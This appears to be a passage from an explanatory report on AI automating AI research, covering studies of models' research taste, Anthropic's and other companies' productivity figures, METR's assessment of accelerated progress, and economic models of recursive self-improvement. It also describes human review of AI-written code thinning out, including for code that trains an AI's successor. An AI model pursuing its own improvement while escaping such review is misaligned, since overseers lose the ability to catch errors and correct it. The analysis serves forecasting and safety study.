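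Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Project's model, assuming that the recent trend continues and that the same skill matters in frontier research. This raised the estimated chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for ASI from mid-2030 to late 2028. They rightly call the substitution naive, since they chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results. The models' final scores, ignoring chip time used, also show no acceleration and have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023.

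Models do less well when they have to choose the problem. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for small experiments that would show whether a new direction was worth pursuing. The models proposed 415 experiments in batches of five and ranked each batch. Other agents then tried to carry out every experiment, and three AI auditors judged the results, rating 194 as sound, valuable and new. The proposing model's top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but not measurably more often than the experiment the model had written down first.

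The proposals were also fairly similar, and 44% matched an experiment on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had drawn up from the papers alone. For one paper, the four larger models each made one attempt as a single researcher and one as a team, and all eight attempts began with the same experiment. A laboratory with a thousand copies of such a model would not get a thousand different lines of research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found something similar across more than 90,000 proposals. The models' choices of research fell well short of what human researchers in the same areas had pursued, and producing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

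Research ideas that differ from other researchers' may reflect bad taste, or they may be good ideas that the whole field has overlooked. To check this, experts reviewed proposals without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals were closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in their expected chance of success. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper were rated worst, which suggests that those ideas were weak rather than overlooked.

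Anthropic tested judgement more directly, by asking models which of two AI safety proposals human researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimated that its own researchers would score 77%. Unlike TasteVal, which scores what the experiments achieved, this test measures agreement with experts. Experts can be wrong about which research will prove useful.

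These results are consistent with each other if research taste has parts that an AI can learn at different speeds. When the problem is fixed and a score arrives within hours, an AI can learn from many attempts, and models now do this as well as experts or better. Feedback on which problem to choose is much slower, since the value of a new direction may take a year to become clear and may never reduce to a single number. Writing code that passes tests and designing software well differ in the same way. A super-coder could probably acquire the taste needed for fixed problems by running quick experiments, but there is little evidence so far that it would learn to choose problems well the same way.

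Laboratories seem to divide the work in a similar way. Kanke cites a 2026 METR assessment of AI agents inside four leading laboratories, which found no sign that any laboratory was leaving decisions about its research agenda or budget to AI. Weston and Foerster want people and AI to keep doing research together, which they call co-improvement. They expect this to reach superintelligence sooner and more safely than AI working alone, because people and AI currently have quite different strengths. They also expect AI to get better at every part of research if developers train it to, as happened with coding. Until it does, a laboratory whose agents can finish an experiment overnight still has to wait for someone to decide which experiments are worth running.

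## What AI laboratories have gained from automated coding so far

Automated coding helps a laboratory build better AI only if the extra code leads to more finished research, and that research leads to better models sooner. AI companies have published figures on each stage, and Anthropic has published far more than the others. Most of these figures come from company records or staff surveys, and in several cases a company's own model did the scoring. In November 2026, METR published an outside examination of Anthropic's data, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication.

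### Code written and merged

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared production codebase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure counts lines that Anthropic's software can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools, not people, produced some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code.

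Other companies' figures were much lower at first. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's chief executive had put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025. It also cited a study in *Science* that estimated AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions from the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. None of these percentages measures how much faster anyone works. An engineer who makes every decision and has a model type the code could report the same share as one who hands over whole projects.

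Anthropic also counts the lines each engineer merges per day. This number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, its share alone was 6.4 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Most of Claude's code is therefore code that people would not otherwise have typed.

Some of the additional code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But the number of lines can also grow because the code for the same job is longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

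In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams to estimate how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic suspected that the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

The extra code also gives engineers more to check, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its Claude website. Many staff, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026.

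### What happened in ordinary software companies

An ordinary software company is a useful comparison because outside researchers could examine its records in detail. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed changes to a codebase that colleagues normally review. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

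The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that growth might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers gained about 12% as soon as they started using AI, and the rest built up as they used it more.

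Even the lower estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They found no sign that developers split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the typical pull request got larger.

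The gain was also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance. AI laboratories work largely on recent code, so they might gain more than an old company with the same tools.

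Reviewers could not keep up with the extra code. Each handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also commented less, and many of their reviews were approvals with no comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

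He and his colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that the company later reversed, so the lighter review did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. But that measure does not capture slow damage to a program's design, which appeared in benchmarks where agents extended their own code. A laboratory that uses an AI to write the training code for the AI's successor would have the same problem, and fewer people would be able to notice it.

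The gain shrinks further between code and finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. An AI laboratory's equivalent of a release is a better model, and writing more code doesn't guarantee one.

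An older METR experiment, now mainly of historical interest, found no gain even at the first stage. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) later estimated that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with newer AI, and new recruits 4% less, though neither estimate ruled out a slowdown. METR said in its February 2026 progress report that the true gain was probably larger. Some developers had refused to take part, or had held back tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Others ran several agents at once, which made their time per task hard to interpret.

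### Research tasks with a clear score

Anthropic gives each model it releases a miniature research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

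The model is superhuman on this task, but Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real speedup in training. The size of the gain depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and AlphaEvolve found far less waste to remove from Google's own training software.

Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when supervised with correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to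 models of the size Anthropic sells.

Anthropic also tested how well models make the small decisions within a project. The company found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The judge preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

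The researcher had chosen badly at these moments. In 127 other cases where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models could give a useful second opinion to a researcher who is stuck, but a laboratory that let them make every decision would also replace many good choices with worse ones.

Anthropic says that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes this as work that AI systems completed while people supervised only its general direction, and gives a figure of 1% for March. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work, and those ratings may overstate Claude's share.

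Even an accurate share would not measure how much faster the laboratory progresses. If people did as much as before and everything Claude led was additional, the laboratory would be doing 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much work as it would without that contribution. If some of the additional work was worth less than the work people chose to do themselves, progress would rise by less than 35%. The calculation also leaves out Claude's help with the other 74%, which may well matter more.

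OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A system that needs this help can still save a researcher a great deal of time, but the pace of the longer tasks depends on people.

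### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents do when they have no numerical score to improve. They gave the agents research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, could judge the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

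One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built to handle. The agents received no hints about promising methods. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, along with $3,000 to spend on model use, chips for experiments, and full internet access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded each agent's work as they would a conference submission.

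The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The human organisers fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The agents did much better than that, but both papers were firmly rejected in the study's own review, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

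Both agents began well, with hypotheses similar to those the authors had first considered. They then tested these hypotheses on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it started writing a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, objected that a few failed attempts could not support such a general conclusion.

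Another copy of the model reviewed the drafts, never recommended accepting one, and identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to discard the approach and start again. Both agents spent less than half of their money for model use.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, in case the original scaffold had caused the failure. This agent found real data to work with, which was an improvement, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and still produced no new contribution. So the failure was not limited to one model or scaffold.

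Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and companies have since released stronger models. Still, the agents had excellent engineering skills and failed for other reasons, which is direct evidence against the idea that coding ability alone is enough for research.

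Against this kind of evidence, Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that cannot write a good conference paper could still do much of the work that improves the next model. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. The best way to find out is to look at how fast the models are improving.

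### The pace of progress

Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In September 2026, the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. It estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The report for a later model, Haiku 5.5, estimated 1.7 times.

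METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and about fifteen interviews with staff. On Anthropic's index, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast in the year since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer, unreleased models.

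METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. On these figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

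| What changed at Anthropic | Gain | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 times | Company records |
| Output per researcher with AI, March 2026 | About 4 times | Median estimate in a staff poll |
| Output per person with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Average estimate in informal staff polls |
| Growth of the capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | METR's analysis of Anthropic's scores |
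| Current pace of progress, counting only the effect of AI | About 1.8 times | Calculated from METR's guess of 80% |

The figures cover different periods, so dividing one by another would be misleading, but the gains in individual output are much larger than the gains in the pace of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the twelvefold estimate was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort, and because a gain for one person does not produce an equal gain for the company.

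If the staff were right, Amdahl's law would imply that the twelvefold gain applied to just under half of the work that determines the pace. The rest might include waiting for chips or deciding what to try. Alternatively, the staff may have overestimated how much AI helped them, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

The gain in pace may also be smaller than it looks. METR warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the general improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The measured gain also depends on the index used. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch's public index, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two months.

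Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics counts for more in Epoch's. He would give more weight to Anthropic's, because he thinks coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop. That is a good reason to watch the index, but an emphasis on coding would also limit what a rise can show, because AI may be speeding up progress mainly on verifiable tasks like coding and much less on research judgement or general ability.

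Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

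The report should change what well-informed people believe. Mowshowitz points out that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Even the bottom of METR's confidence interval for the index is above that range, although the interval covers the whole acceleration, not only AI's contribution.

METR also heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and saw only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. This supports the weaker form of the second step, in which people supply the judgement that the AI lacks. It does not show what a narrow super-coder could do, because Claude is a general model and the measured gain includes its help with reading, analysis and planning.

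The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical in September, before METR published its findings. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he argued that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of the research process, and that there was no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. METR's findings count against the second claim, though they rest partly on private data and on models that Naam could not have examined.

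Naam's main estimate, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is harder to refute by pointing to a faster pace, because each gain has to bring about the next, and a single doubling of the pace doesn't meet that condition.

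## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Whether progress at Anthropic and other laboratories keeps accelerating depends on two opposing effects that Hanson described in 1998. A better AI is better at research, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. Progress accelerates only if the AI's research ability grows faster than this difficulty. Economists have long studied the same two effects in other technologies, and most recent models of recursive self-improvement use their equation.

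### The growth equation

Ord starts from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work an AI gets out of a unit of computing power. In Jones's model, *A* rises over time *t* at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- *δ* is a constant for how productive that labour is.
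- *λ*, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they duplicate some of each other's work.
- *β*, which is above 0, measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

With a fixed number of human researchers, *A* can't grow even exponentially, because *β* holds the power of *A* below 1. AI researchers change this because their number depends on *A*. If AI does all the research on an amount of computing power *C*, then *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting that into the equation gives

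d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If computing power stays fixed, everything in front of *A* is a constant, *k*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*, where *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

Growth is exponential when the returns exponent, *r*, is 1, and slower than exponential when *r* is below 1. When *λ* is greater than *β*, *r* is above 1 and growth is faster than exponential.

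Suppose that *A* starts at 1, *k* is 1 per year and *λ* is 0.6. Each doubling of *A* doubles the AI labour, which makes research 2^0.6 = 1.52 times as fast. If *β* is 0.4, the next doubling is 1.32 times as hard, so the growth rate rises by 15%, and after *t* years *A* is 1 / (1 − 0.2*t*)^5. If *β* is 0.8, the next doubling is 1.74 times as hard, so the growth rate falls by 13%, and *A* is (1 + 0.2*t*)^5.

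| Year | *β* = 0.8, so *r* = 0.8 | *β* = 0.4, so *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | Diverges |

The two paths are hard to tell apart at first. After a year they differ by less than a quarter, and measurements of AI progress are too imprecise to detect a difference that small.

At year 5, the path with *r* = 1.2 goes to infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He compares the equation to exponential growth, which often describes a process well at first but fails as the process nears a limit. AI software will meet limits too, such as the best algorithm that could run on a given chip, or gaps in the training data. The equation is useful for predicting how fast *A* approaches them. If the limit were 1,000 times the starting level, and nothing slowed progress on the way, the path with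 *r* = 1.2 would reach it in 3.7 years and the path with *r* = 0.8 in about 15.

When *A* reaches 32, the same chips run 32 times as many copies of the original system, none of them smarter, so Ord also calls his efficiency explosion a labour explosion. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that treating all labour as interchangeable has the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

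### When AI does only the coding

The step from *L* to *C* × *A* assumes that AI can replace all research labour. This is the most important assumption for the narrow proposal, because a super-coder would replace only some of that labour.

Tadepalli models research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a share *α* and people have to do the rest. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. However efficient the AI becomes, research output can't rise above

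*H* / (1 − *α*)^(1 / (1 − *σ*))

Here *H* is what the human researchers could produce alone, and *σ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well one task can stand in for another. If *σ* is 0 and AI does half the tasks, output can at most double, which is Amdahl's limit again. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, it can reach at most 5.9 times *H*.

Near that ceiling, a more efficient AI adds almost no research, so *λ* drops out of the exponent and *r* falls to 1 − *β*, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. Under these assumptions, a system that can only code cannot start an explosion, no matter how well it codes. It speeds up research by a fixed factor, and then the growth rate declines as it would have without AI.

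The next table applies this to the explosive example, with *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, assuming that coding is half of all research tasks and that the laboratory has unlimited coding labour from the first day.

| Who does the research | *r* | *A* after five years |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0.6 | 16 |
| People with unlimited coding, *σ* = 0 | 0.6 | 33 |
| People with unlimited coding, *σ* = 0.61 | 0.6 | About 120 |
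| AI alone | 1.2 | Diverges |

Unlimited coding would still help a lot, since software 120 times as efficient would be a huge advance on software 16 times as efficient. But the gain comes from a single speed-up, and each improvement still makes the next one harder.

This changes if AI keeps learning to do more of the tasks. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as the technology improves, but never reaches zero. An explosion then requires both that AI become more efficient fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and that the human share shrink fast enough to keep raising the ceiling. If AI took over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the laboratory would only spread the same computing power across more tasks.

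The AI in the narrow proposal doesn't have to start out able to do all of AI research, but it must move steadily beyond coding into tasks that depend on research taste, such as choosing experiments. A super-coder that never acquired these skills would at best meet the requirement for efficiency.

### How long each round takes

In the equation with *A*^*r*, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this results from the choice of formula. If the rate of improvement is instead proportional to *A* × log *A*, *A* grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another.

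Ord's other correction has larger consequences. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain immediately helped with research. In practice, an improvement can help with the next one only after it is finished, which often requires training a new model. He calls the time each round takes the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, *A* can't diverge in finite time, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

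The effect is large even over a few years. The table uses the explosive example, with *r* = 1.2, except that each gain takes effect only at the end of a round.

| Generation time | *A* after five years |
|---|---|
| One year | 76 |
| Six months | About 370 |
| Three months | About 2,400 |
| Zero | Diverges |

*A* diverges only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord illustrates this with Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which AI researchers run on the chips they are improving. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and the whole infinite series takes four years. The size of each gain hardly matters, because adding the same amount every round would be enough if the rounds shortened like this, and even enormous gains would not be enough otherwise.

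Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. The loops that could improve AI take anywhere from seconds for a better scaffold to months for better pretraining and decades for a new way of manufacturing chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because each covers only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. This is a particular problem for a super-coder, because code alone can drive only the fast loops, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's rewriting of its scaffold.

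Forethought is more optimistic about training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a system with ten times as much effective computing power. By repeating this, it could keep shortening its training runs, so Forethought expects the need for training to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Ord accepts the logic but expects the time to reach some minimum. He therefore considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while the time between generations falls, then become a fast but steady exponential, and finally slow as the AI approaches its limits. Even the steady stage could be dangerous, because AI progress at a constant ten times the current pace would bring a decade's worth of advances each year.

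*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes a delay between an improvement and the extra research productivity it brings. It treats generating, evaluating, training and deploying a successor as one system, in which part of the gain can be lost.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers have tried to measure whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour would grow. They usually estimate *λ*/*β*, often called the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. *λ*/*β* is above 1 exactly when *r* is above 1, but the two can have different values. In the examples with *r* = 1.2 and *r* = 0.8, *λ*/*β* is 1.5 and 0.75.

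Forethought explains the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two copies. The threshold for the next doubling is four papers, twice as many as the first took, because two copies would write them in the same two months. If it takes six papers, the copies need three months and progress slows down. If it takes only three, they need a month and a half and progress speeds up.

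The historical figures come from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, which compares the growth of research effort with the improvement of software in five fields. Forethought reports the central estimates.

| Field | Central estimate of returns | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Not given here |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
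| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The central estimate is above 1 for four of the five fields but below 1 for chess, which has the best data. Only the solvers for logic problems have an interval entirely above 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn that a common shortcut, dividing the growth rate of the software by the growth rate of the research effort, probably gives far too high a figure for chess.

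Forethought estimates a range of 1 to 4 for AI software, based on figures like these plus an allowance for better post-training and new capabilities, which measures of efficiency miss. It then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2, because all the historical progress happened while researchers were getting more computing power every year. If *λ* is 0.6, the adjusted range corresponds to *r* from 0.4 to 1.3, which includes both a clear slowdown and an explosion.

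Progress could still be rapid even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Suppose software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. With returns of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a total improvement of about 30-fold in less than a year. With returns of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Yudkowsky had asked for this kind of analysis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He recast his 1998 condition for a self-sustaining loop as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains by using its current ability to improve itself. He proposed that each side of the debate write down its assumed curve of returns so others could check it against history.

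His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He argued that the later step should have taken far longer if improvements to the brain had become drastically harder to find. This is reasonable evidence that improvements don't become drastically harder to find just below the human level. It is weaker evidence about a software explosion, because brains also grew much larger over that period, and an AI on fixed hardware can't add computing power in the same way.

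### Whether labour can replace computing power

AI research requires computing power both for experiments and for running the AI that designs them. If an intelligence explosion multiplies the number of AI researchers a thousandfold while the hardware stays fixed, each has a thousandth as many chips to experiment with. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. Enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

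| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | The example with *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | *λ* greater than *β* | Explodes |
| Exactly 1 | *λ* × (labour's share) greater than *β* | Slows down if labour's share is half |
| Below 1 | *β* below 0 | Slows down |

In the last row, ideas would have to get easier to find as the technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because a fixed team of people could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

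One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers uses the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by shifting their spending heavily towards chips, the two inputs are substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

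But the largest models also grew enormously over those years, so a useful experiment may have needed more computing power too. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

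The data can't show which estimate is right. They include only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. They point out that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed.

The disagreement is about how large researchers' experiments need to be. Forethought points out that more efficient algorithms let any given experiment run with less computing power, so that one day a researcher might train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop. That helps if experiments of a fixed size remain informative, but not if researchers have to test ideas near the frontier, because the same algorithms also make the frontier models more powerful. Forethought's best evidence that small experiments are enough is that OpenAI predicted some properties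 of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

Better code saves some computing time, but choosing a small experiment that shows how a large model will behave depends mostly on research taste. For a super-coder without that taste, each improvement would be less likely to make the next one easier.

### Limits from data and hardware

Sebastian Benthall made a more general argument for such limits in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He reasoned that to become dangerously powerful, an AI would need to predict its environment much better than people can. He modelled it as an agent that starts with some beliefs and updates them by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. Rewriting its own algorithms gives such an agent no new evidence, and its computing power limits how much it can do with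 the evidence it has. He concluded that self-modification alone could not produce runaway intelligence, and that policy should focus on who can collect and store data.

The argument works well for facts about the outside world, since even a perfectly written weather program can't use measurements that nobody has taken. The argument is less convincing for AI research, because an AI can produce some of the data it needs by running experiments or attempting problems whose answers it can check. This uses computing power, so the shortage of data partly becomes a shortage of chips. Benthall also doesn't show that current algorithms are close to the best possible use of their data and hardware. Forethought expects the first AI able to automate AI research to need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave a lot of room for improvement.

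*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that hardware limits the gains from algorithms in another way. Much of the past progress in algorithms has helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms improve AI capabilities only until they outgrow the available computing power, and progress then stops until somebody buys more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs only because they expected runs to get larger, and they might have looked for different ones if computing power had stayed fixed.

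Hardware won't stay fixed in practice either. Cunningham and colleagues note that better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn make AI better still. The world's stock of AI chips is growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. This growth could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but the pace would then depend on factories, power stations and investors.

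### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three quantities:

1. how much software efficiency rises when research effort rises
2. how much capability rises when software efficiency rises
3. how much research effort rises when capability rises

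An acceleration sustains itself if the product of two quantities is above 1. The first is taken to be 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the second, making software 2.7 times as efficient is estimated to add about 6.5 points to the index, so the loop sustains itself if 6.5 extra points make a laboratory's research at least 2.7 times as productive. That is about 15% per point, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

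To estimate the actual gain, they take the fourfold increase in output that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview and spread it over the 16 points that AI gained after Claude Code appeared in February 2025. This gives about 9% per point, so they conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

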